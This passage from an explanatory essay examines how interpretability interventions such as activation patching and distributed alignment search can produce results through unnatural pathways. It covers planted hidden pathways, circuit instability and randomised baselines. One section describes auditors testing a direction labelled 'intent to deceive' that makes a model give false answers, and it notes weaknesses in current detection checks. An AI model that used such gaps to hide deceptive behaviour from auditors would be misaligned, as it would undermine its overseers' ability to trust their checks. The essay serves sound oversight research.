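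√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 ≈ 1.41*r*.

The new point lies outside the disc, although each of its two numbers occurs naturally.

Mixing coordinates from different points can also produce a point outside almost any other shape. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem, because each coordinate can take any value in its interval whatever the others are. After the box is rotated by 45 degrees, mixing coordinates can produce points outside it. So whether it is safe to patch some of an activation's coordinates depends partly on the basis.

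The proof does not show how often researchers push activations outside the natural range, or how far. It also does not cover patching the whole activation at a hook point, because that vector comes from an ordinary run. The vector may still not fit with the rest of the run it is patched into.

### How distributed alignment search intervenes

If the stored axes are unsuitable, researchers can look for better ones. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, does this for an algorithm that a researcher has proposed. For the indirect object task, the algorithm might include a variable for which of the two names comes first. DAS learns an alignment map, usually a rotation, that is supposed to place this variable in a few coordinates of its own. (Researchers limit what the map can do because a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm.)

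To change the variable, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and rotates both activations. They copy the chosen coordinates from one activation to the other, rotate the result back and let the network continue. When the variable takes up a single direction *v* of length one, this amounts to

new *h* = *h* + (*p*′ − *p*) · *v*,

where *p* and *p*′ measure how far the original and the source activation extend along *v*.

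The algorithm specifies what the output should be after the change. DAS adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches on new inputs. Researchers still use DAS to look for the directions that carry a concept, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

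DAS could in principle find axes along which the natural states form a box, but it is trained only to produce the right outputs. Grant and colleagues tested DAS and two other interventions on a language model. One of the others adds the average difference between two groups of activations, and the other replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Grant and colleagues say this difference does not by itself make the methods invalid or their results wrong.

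### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the natural range matters only if it affects something the researcher makes a claim about. In GPT-2 small, a matrix *W* turns an MLP's 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the result. If *v* is a change within those dimensions, then *Wv* = 0 and

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*.

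Grant and colleagues call a divergence of this kind harmless to many claims because it doesn't affect what later layers compute. What later layers compute might also depend only on whether a number is positive. Suppose the number is usually 5 in one kind of sentence and 1 in another. Patching the 1 into a sentence of the first kind may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the later layers compute the same thing because both numbers are positive.

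A pernicious divergence activates a pathway that the network does not use on natural inputs. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active, and otherwise to class B. Ordinary class A inputs activate only the first or second unit. They took two class B inputs and added the average difference between the classes, which changed both answers to A. For one input, the change came through the first unit, as it might for a real member of class A. For the other, it came entirely through the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

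An intervention can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example by adding a number that represents context. Activating the third unit then leaves the answer at A when that number is below 0.75, but above 0.75 it changes the answer to a third class, C, which no context value below 1 would produce on ordinary inputs. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

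Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. A change that *W* cancels out is harmless to a claim about the MLP's output, but not to a claim about how much each neuron contributes to it. If someone only wants to control a model, it may not matter that the control works through an unusual pathway, but it matters a great deal if they say that the model normally uses that pathway. Researchers sometimes need to leave the natural range, for instance to check that a direction has no effect. Grant and colleagues therefore think that nobody can list all the harmless divergences without first deciding which claims are at stake.

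### A dispute in which both sides shared the measurements

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can create an "interpretability illusion". They illustrate it with a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

output = 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃ = *x*.

The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Copying the third number from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, also gives an output of 5. This patch splits the difference of 4 in the first number equally between the first two numbers, adding 2 to each, which produces (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

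On ordinary inputs, the first number varies but has no effect. The second is always zero, though it could have an effect if it changed. The patch uses the variation in the first to make the second nonzero. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the MLP of layer 8. It lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the indirect object task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names in the opening clause had changed places. They measured how much of the logit difference (LD) each patch removed:

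reduction = 1 − LD patched / LD original.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of this direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
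| The part of this direction that the Name Mover Heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They repeated the experiment and found an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, which they describe as approximately the same as the original results. Both groups concluded that this MLP in GPT-2 small does little to carry the order of the names. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had worked on parts of the original paper,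 whose three authors all commented on a draft of the reply.

Fodor thought that scientists with opposed theories often agree on which experiment would decide between them and on its result. These two groups agreed on the result but not on what would decide the matter.

They first disagreed about which score mattered. Makelov and colleagues rely on the 46.7%, because several parts of the model usually carry the same signal. One part that removes half the logit difference may rarely change the answer alone, but three such parts together would. Wu and colleagues rely on the 4.2%, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50% although the model's answer had not changed. This warning is fair, but at GPT-2 small's average logit difference, a 46.7% reduction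 lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1.

Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the ineffective part of a direction. They apply it to the third hidden number in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of the signal. The test reduces this direction to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction seems to fail the test.

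But this calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. Rescaled to length one, the vector gives 5, so the genuine direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse. What remains of (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test distinguishes genuine directions from illusory ones.

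Wu and colleagues have a better objection to an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that the algorithm here is only "return the other prompt's answer", which any model that returns answers could satisfy, and that a direction trained on one pair need not work for any other.

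The two groups disagreed most deeply over the word "illusion". Both point out that rotating the small network's hidden layer can make the supposedly illusory direction look like the genuine one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network can have several correct descriptions, much as *x* − *x* + *x* contains more than one copy of *x*. On this view, DAS has found a fact about the network's geometry. Similarly, one could say that the MLP in GPT-2 small carries two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them.

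Makelov and colleagues admit that the true explanation of a network is hard to define, but they think such cancellation is unlikely. They expect to find a direction like this in any MLP that lies between two parts of the network that exchange information, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs contained strong signals that cancelled. Their best evidence is that they also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which counts against these directions in the same way that randomisation counted against some saliency maps.

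*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses the same numbers and interprets the contrast between 46.7% and −8% as an effect that the network does not produce. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice of Makelov and colleagues to patch the residual stream. It also chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, so that mixing their values is less likely to create an unnatural state.

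### Planting pathways to create a known answer

The two groups had no independent way to check which interventions worked through GPT-2's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with known answers by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

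Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP, and only above a threshold *b*:

activity = max(0, signal − *b*).

Liu and Chen set *b* slightly above the highest signal on any of their test prompts. In an invented example, the signal never exceeds 4.0 on those prompts and *b* is 4.2, so the unit's activity is 0. If an intervention raises the signal to 5.0, its activity rises to 0.8 and the unit can push the model towards one of the two answers.

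They ran 1,405,500 interventions and could compare the results when the planted pathways were on and when they were off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Both sides of the earlier dispute could accept this test because it does not depend on how anyone interprets the patched direction.

On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones, so a large distance was not a sign of the wrong mechanism. They scored each altered activation by its distance to the nearest natural one and calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. The AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, whereas an uninformative score would give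 0.5. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

This is a problem for software that checks interventions by distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, the networks that score answers when language models are trained. The library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how natural activations vary, is large. It then classifies the divergence as harmless if the effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. In Liu and Chen's experiments, Mahalanobis distance did better than chance on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did no better than chance and usually did worse. Effect size is unlikely to help much in such cases, because every successful intervention, genuine or not, changes the answer.

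### Checking what happens after the intervention

Liu and Chen propose looking at later layers instead. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range and measure how much of the model's preference disappears:

hidden contribution = loss in preference / typical natural preference.

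Suppose an intervention produces a logit difference of 3 in favour of "she", and holding the neurons within their ranges changes this to 0.5 in favour of "he", a loss of 3.5. If the typical size of the logit difference on natural prompts is also 3.5, the hidden contribution is 3.5/3.5 = 1.

When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges, this test had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00. The setup partly explains these high scores, since holding a planted unit at zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen therefore also planted pathways that spread their effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each neuron within its own range, so that only the combination of values was unusual. On the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

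In the disc example, each coordinate of the point (*r*, *r*) is still between −*r* and *r*, so checking them separately would reveal nothing wrong. The test only checks whether a state lies in a box around the natural states, and these pathways operate in the corners of that box, where there are no natural states.

Liu and Chen tried to detect such combinations by first moving the later activations towards the pattern of their 30 nearest natural neighbours. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models, and to 0.85 on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the "he" or "she" task it was only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2 small. Liu and Chen regard these pathways as an open problem.

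### Why a successful search can find the wrong pathway

DAS searches for whatever direction produces the intended output, so it can also find a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove neurons outside their ranges, it relied heavily on those pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81–100% of the successes.

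This weakens Wu and colleagues' defence. Requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, which changed only 4.2% of the answers. But with planted pathways in the same model, DAS changed the answer in 87–91% of cases, and 90–95% of these successes relied mainly on the pathways. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that DAS has found the normal mechanism. However, how much DAS relies on a planted pathway depends on what other signals the model has. On the "is" or "are" task, where GPT-2 small has a strong signal of its own, at most about 7% of successes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

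A learned direction can also make a result harder to reproduce. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and settings on a different processor. The number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, partly because DAS training had turned out differently. Researchers who want the same measurements may therefore need to share the learned directions as well as the code that finds them.

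One remedy is to train DAS to stay closer to the natural range. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls altered activations towards natural ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model, a mild penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, though they warn that hidden pathways could remain. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2 small. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the model's genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

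Researchers can also move activations along a path that stays among natural states. If a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle, where there may be no natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve instead. This avoids unnatural states at the point of intervention, but can still produce an unusual combination in later layers.

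### Signs of the problem in unmodified models

Planted pathways show that an intervention can mislead, but not how often this happens in unaltered models. Liu and Chen applied their test to the four original models and counted the successful interventions with a hidden contribution above 1. For patching, average-difference interventions and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

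They also ran DAS without letting it use the direction it had already found or the directions along which the activations varied most. If that removed the genuine signal, any success would be suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, with one of these main directions excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, but none of these successes depended on activity outside the usual ranges, probably because the genuine signal extends over several directions.

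In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, with one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task had a hidden contribution above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the "he" or "she" task. All came from interventions at the last word and involved normally active neurons that went outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot switch off a pathway they did not plant. Holding neurons within their usual ranges may also disturb other parts of the model and so exaggerate the hidden contribution.

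The low figures for the other models are reassuring only about some kinds of pathway. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to their planted cases, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which individual neurons went outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of their values was unusual. If GPT-2 small or the Pythia models contain pathways of the second kind, this test would probably have missed them.

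### From a changed output to a normal mechanism

Suppose the developer who labelled a direction "intent to deceive" found it with DAS, and patching along it makes the model give false answers. The auditor can run the same patch and count the same false answers. The developer and auditor can also agree that patching along the direction is sufficient to produce false answers on the tested prompts, whichever pathway is responsible. That would be enough if they only wanted to know whether someone with access to the model's internals could make it mislead people.

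To claim that the model uses this direction when it gives false answers without the patch, the developer must also assume that the patch works through the same pathways that produce those answers. The auditor may accept this. If the auditor thinks the direction is part of the normal mechanism but represents role-play, both sides can treat the patch as evidence about that mechanism and disagree only about what the direction represents.

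But if the auditor suspects that DAS has found a pathway the model never uses, the auditor and developer disagree about the assumption itself, and repeating the patch will not help. They could check whether the direction is active when the model gives false answers without intervention, patch the whole residual stream at the same point, or hold later neurons within their usual ranges. If the false answers disappeared in the last test, the developer would have to explain why they depended on activity that does not normally occur. If the false answers continued, the auditor could still suspect that the neurons' values were each normal but combined in an unusual way, which Liu and Chen could not reliably detect.

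## From individual measurements to stable effects: Bogen and Woodward on data and phenomena

The developer and the auditor could run all these tests on a single prompt and get exact numbers. But the developer's claim is about how the model behaves in general, including on prompts nobody has tried, so both need a way to infer stable effects from individual measurements. In 1988, the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward argued that this step is much more important for understanding science than whether observation depends on theory.

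### The melting point of lead

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguish data, such as thermometer readings, from phenomena, such as the melting point of lead. They argue that data are evidence for phenomena and that theories explain phenomena. They therefore reject the common view that scientific theories explain what scientists observe.

To find the melting point, an experimenter can put powdered lead in a thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes colour. Each reading depends on the purity of the lead, the gap between the lead and the sensor, and how quickly she notices the change. Suppose that five readings are 327.2, 327.6, 327.4, 327.9 and 327.4 degrees. Their mean is 327.5, which is not one of the readings. If the errors are independent, similar in size, and as likely to be too high as too low, the mean is a good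 estimate of the true melting point. The standard error shows how uncertain the estimate is:

standard error = standard deviation of the readings / √(number of readings).

Here it is 0.26/√5, or about 0.12, so the experimenter would report 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees.

A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why the fourth reading was 327.9, because that reading also depended on the tube, the sensor and the experimenter. Even if someone traced all these causes, the explanation would cover only one reading in one laboratory. Phenomena, by contrast, occur in many settings, and scientists can usually detect them in more than one way. Bogen and Woodward suspect that an effect is an artefact if it appears with only one very specialised procedure.

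### Judging data without the theory under test

Bogen and Woodward describe cases in which scientists judged data reliable or unreliable without explaining them. They use these cases to answer the objection that scientists have to explain their data before they can trust them.

In 1973 physicists at CERN were looking for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction predicted by a new theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces. They took about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, and roughly 100 seemed to show such an interaction. The main sign was the absence of the long straight track left by a muon, a particle that other interactions of this kind produce. However, stray neutrons could produce the same picture, and the physicists could not calculate from theory how many there were. They made several rough estimates, which agreed well enough to set an upper limit. They also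 expected most of the events caused by neutrons to occur near the walls of the chamber, but the events they had photographed were spread fairly evenly through most of it. A second laboratory found neutral currents using electronic detectors instead of photographs.

These arguments relied on assumptions about neutrons, but a physicist who doubted the new theory could accept them, which makes them neutral in Fodor's sense.

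Scientists can also test whether an instrument or observer is reliable without knowing how it works. In the 1920s, laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether carbon and similar elements emit protons when alpha particles hit them. Both relied on people who counted faint flashes on a screen. The Cambridge group found that the Vienna observers kept reporting the flashes they attributed to protons even with the supposed source fully shielded. This showed that the reports were unreliable, and it required no theory of vision.

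A similar approach would help Hanson's two microbiologists, who disagree about whether a shape on a slide is an organ of the cell or a product of the stain. Bogen and Woodward point out that someone with this worry can try a different stain or look at an unstained specimen. Neither test requires a detailed theory of how the stain works.

Statistics and replication can undermine data in the same way. Critics of telepathy experiments point to poor randomisation, uncontrolled cues and effects that shrink as the measurements improve. They usually cannot say what produced a particular result. Bogen and Woodward think they do not have to, because there is nothing for a theory to explain until better experiments establish a phenomenon. They add that scientists' theories about basic causes often change dramatically, while established phenomena usually survive. This would be surprising if scientists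 had to rely on those theories to judge their data.

### Three levels in the indirect object task

The same division works for experiments on GPT-2 small, such as the one in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored the output of head 9.9.

| Level | Lead | Indirect object task |
|---|---|---|
| Datum | One thermometer reading | The effect of restoring head 9.9 for one pair of sentences |
| Phenomenon | Lead melts at about 327 degrees | Head 9.9 supports the right name across many sentences and protocols |
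| Explanation | A theory of molecular structure | The head attends to the indirect object and copies its name |

The entry for head 9.9 in the middle row is only a candidate phenomenon, and how good a candidate it is depends on whether it describes the direction or the size of the effect. Restoring the head and destroying it both indicate that it supports the right name, but the size of the effect differs greatly (2.58 against 0.29), so a claim about size has to specify the protocol. For head 10.7, even the direction changes once the Name Mover Heads are gone, so the phenomenon is that the head opposes the right name while those heads are intact.

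Bogen and Woodward argue partly that nobody could trace all the causes of a thermometer reading taken as lead melts. This part of the argument fails for neural networks, because researchers can trace every step that leads to a patching score. The rest still holds, because researchers can't learn anything about the next pair of sentences from a complete trace for one pair.

The scatter also has a different cause. Thermometer readings vary mainly because of errors around one true value. A correctly computed patching score is exact for its pair of sentences, so different scores mean that the model responds differently. Suppose restoring a head has an effect of 4 on half of the sentences and 1 on the other half. The average of 2.5 describes neither half, and a better instrument would not bring the scores closer together. The average would also change if the researcher used more sentences of one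 kind, so it partly reflects which sentences she chose.

For researchers looking for neutral evidence, agreement about a stable effect is therefore more useful than agreement about a single number. Ines and Ravi can easily agree on the score for one sentence, but they learn little from it. If they agree that head 10.7 opposes the right name across many sentences and several replacement values, they both have something to explain, and the result does not depend on one replacement value that Ravi distrusts.

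Agreement about phenomena is harder to reach than agreement about data, because interpretability researchers have to agree on which sentences belong to the same task and which protocols ought to give the same answer. Bogen and Woodward describe a disagreement of this kind between the psychologists Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber, who both tested patients with frontal lobe damage. Milner concluded that the damage makes it hard to give up a failing strategy, while Teuber concluded that it impairs a kind of coordination between movement and the senses. Each could accept the other's test scores and still deny that they revealed the phenomenon the other described.

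### McAllister on the many patterns in one data set

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, argues that researchers do not discover which phenomena exist. He starts from a mathematical fact, that any set of data is the sum of a simple pattern and a remainder. For example,

*F*(*x*) = (*a* sin ω*x* + *b* cos ω*x*) + *R*(*x*),

where the part in brackets is a regular wave and *R*(*x*) is whatever the wave leaves out. Someone could choose a different wave, or a line, and get a different remainder. Every data set therefore contains infinitely many patterns, each with its own amount of noise.

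Bogen and Woodward hold that phenomena exist in the world and not just in people's descriptions of it, so McAllister asks them what distinguishes the patterns that correspond to phenomena. Woodward had suggested that such patterns are stable and fairly simple, but McAllister replies that infinitely many patterns are. Researchers could reduce the number by limiting the noise, but they would have to choose the limit. He concludes that each researcher decides which patterns to count as phenomena. One scientist may see the readings for lead as a constant with some noise, and another as a curve that depends on air pressure. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton described them as slightly different curves that fit with less noise.

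Researchers who patch a network face the same choice. Suppose a head's scores on four sentences are 3, 1, 3 and 1. Ines reports an average effect of 2 with a lot of noise. Ravi notices that the score is 3 when the indirect object is the first name in the sentence and 1 when it is the second, and reports a pattern with no noise.

These reports are compatible, and either researcher can check both on new sentences. McAllister accepts this much, since he says that researchers discover the patterns in a data set and decide only which of them to call phenomena. On his view, Ines and Ravi can still agree that a stated pattern holds with a stated amount of noise. But his argument challenges the idea that the network determines which pattern needs explaining. If Ines wants to explain the average and Ravi wants to explain the difference between the two kinds of sentence, no measurement will show that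 either has chosen wrongly.

McAllister goes too far in saying that all the patterns have an equal claim. Many curves that fit five readings will fail on the sixth, and an experimenter can change the air pressure to see whether the melting point moves as a given curve predicts. Infinitely many curves will survive any finite number of such tests, but people in a dispute usually need to compare only two or three patterns, which such tests can do.

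Woodward restated and defended the distinction in a 2011 article. Nora Boyd, a philosopher of science, cites it to support the view that philosophers need to look closely at how people produce data to understand what the data are evidence for. Knowing how the data were produced also helps to answer McAllister. A bare list of five temperatures fits any number of curves, but a record of the air pressure at each reading lets others check whether the scatter follows the pressure.

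### Keeping measurements usable for rival theories

Boyd (2018), in *Evidence Enriched*, proposes that a piece of evidence should include the original data, every later stage of processing, and information about how people collected and processed the data. Someone with a different theory can then go back to a stage that does not rely on assumptions they reject and reprocess the data from there.

Ancient Chinese astronomers, for instance, recorded "guest stars", "bushy stars" and "broom stars". Modern astronomers want to know which of these were supernovae, but the old categories do not match the new ones. Broom stars had tails, so they were comets. Guest stars included supernovae, but some moved and may have been comets. Historians have used the dates and descriptions in the records to work out that the supernova of 1054 was last visible on 6 April 1056. Astronomers now use such dates to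 test models of how supernovae develop.

Such records can also prevent wrong conclusions from a result. Boyd describes a neutral-current experiment whose original design would have recorded an event only if it produced a muon. The apparatus would then have detected no neutral currents, whether or not they existed. The physicists noticed the problem in time, but even if they had not, anyone who knew about the muon requirement could have seen that the result was no evidence against neutral currents. Similarly, if the protocol states that the researcher saved only a logit difference, Ravi can allow for what that measurement leaves out.

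Interpretability researchers can repeat an experiment if they still have the weights, the prompts and the code, which gives them an advantage over astronomers, who cannot repeat a supernova. They lose this advantage if the experiment used a hosted model that its developer has since withdrawn.

Boyd also uses these records to reconcile results that seem to conflict. Edwin Hubble's data put the universe's expansion rate at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while the Planck satellite's data put it at 67.8. Boyd argues that the two results are consistent once each is stated with the assumptions behind it. But the universe has only one current expansion rate, so at least one set of assumptions must be wrong. The two results for head 9.9 can both be correct, because they come from different experiments.

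### How much circuits change when the prompts change

If a circuit is a stable feature of a model, researchers should find much the same circuit when they repeat the search with slightly different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that a connection's effect is a volatile random variable and not a fixed property.

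This scatter alone would not stop researchers from finding a stable average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 independently chosen prompts is only 5% of the mean. But a circuit is a list of connections, and researchers need a rule for which ones to include. Suppose they keep every connection with an average effect above 0.100. A connection that averages 0.101 on one set of prompts and 0.099 on another will be in one circuit but not the other, although its effect has hardly changed.

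Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits varied by bootstrapping. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them.

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 16 of them, they contain 24 distinct connections in total, so their index is 16/24, or 0.67. The researchers found the same average for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They then repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

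| Model (indirect object task) | Bootstrapped datasets | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Across all the models and tasks, the average for bootstrapped datasets was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8. To score above 0.8, two circuits of 20 connections each would have to share at least 18. None of the three models reaches that threshold on the indirect object task.

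The circuits were much more alike when the datasets were new than when they were bootstrapped. A bootstrapped dataset contains fewer distinct prompts than a new one of the same size, so a shortage of distinct prompts may explain part of the instability. Méloux and colleagues also say that some of it may come from limited samples or estimation errors, both problems that researchers could reduce.

Later work supports this for one kind of variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) present a more accurate way of estimating effects and report that it substantially reduces the variation between samples of prompts. They also find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so the problem of wording remains. Because people can express a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers will easily find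 one circuit that covers all of them. The paraphrases that Méloux and colleagues tried changed the circuits less than bootstrapping did, so the effect of wording probably depends on how much the templates differ.

A high Jaccard index does not guarantee an informative circuit. On a task where the model must match a verb to a singular or plural noun, the index for GPT-2 small was a perfect 1.00. But the circuit consisted of a single connection in nearly all the settings that Méloux and colleagues tried for this model and task.

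The index can also be low when circuits share the most important connections, because it counts all connections equally. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings of the search at once and collected 330 circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common connection, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. On Bogen and Woodward's account, the importance of that connection is a better candidate for a phenomenon than any of the 330 circuits.

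### Effects that also appear in untrained networks

An effect can be stable across prompts and still have nothing to do with what a model has learned. Neuroscientists demonstrated a related problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis ran a very large number of tests without correcting for that number. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 of them.

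Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues did something similar with the language model BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They set all of BERT's weights to random values, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these results.

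They also trained a probe on the activations, and it predicted sentiment with what they call nontrivial accuracy. Correcting for multiple tests does not fully address a result like this. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe could learn which vectors tend to come from words like "awful". The probe's success could be repeatable, but it would be a mistake to credit it to something the network had learned.

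Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the trained network with a randomised one, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, and reporting an effect only if it is clearly larger in the trained network. Like shielding the source in the Vienna experiment, this removes the supposed cause to see whether the effect is still reported. For probes, they find that the comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects look much smaller. They call this comparison a low bar. Researchers can also compare the trained network with a partly trained version, or with a copy in which only one block has new random weights, to find out where an effect comes from.

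### Repeatable patterns in latent reasoning models

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* examines patterns that other researchers had found and interpreted as signs of reasoning. The models it studies replace written reasoning steps with internal vectors called latent thoughts. One of them, Coconut, feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input. Its trainers teach it to do this by gradually replacing written steps with these vectors. Another, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into them. The researchers trained versions of both from GPT-2 small on two tasks: following links through a graph of concepts and solving arithmetic word problems.

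On the graph task, Coconut gives more probability to concepts on the right path after each thought, and its probabilities become less spread out. Earlier researchers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which considers all the options at one depth before moving deeper. If the feedback between thoughts produces the search, a model without that feedback should not show the same pattern.

The researchers built such a model by using the same sequence of training as Coconut, but with learned placeholder tokens instead of vectors fed back from the previous step. The pattern appeared anyway. In another version, they kept the feedback but disrupted the order of training, and the pattern reversed. On the arithmetic task, earlier researchers had found that CODI's thoughts, when decoded, matched the intermediate results of a calculation. The model with placeholder tokens produced such matches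 more often than CODI did.

They also removed the thoughts and measured how often each model still gave the right answer.

| Model | Graph task, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% and 97.8% | 35.7% and 7.7% |
| Coconut with disrupted training | 96.0% and 91.8% | 30.8% and 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% and 80.0% | 41.8% and 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% and 95.6% | 26.4% and 21.4% |

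Removing Coconut's thoughts barely affects its accuracy on the graph task, where they seem to show a search, but it loses most of its accuracy on arithmetic without them. Since other parts of a model can compensate for a removal, the researchers also used patching. They ran each model on a problem with a different answer and inserted the thoughts from the original problem. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the original output. On arithmetic, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, inserting all the thoughts together restored more of the original output than any other patch they tried.

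People who disagree about whether Coconut searches the graph can still agree that the probabilities rise in this way. The pattern is repeatable enough to be a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense, and it still needs an explanation. But because the pattern also appears in a model with no feedback between its thoughts, the training sequence that the two models share is a more likely cause than a search that depends on feedback.

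## How the same measurements support different descriptions

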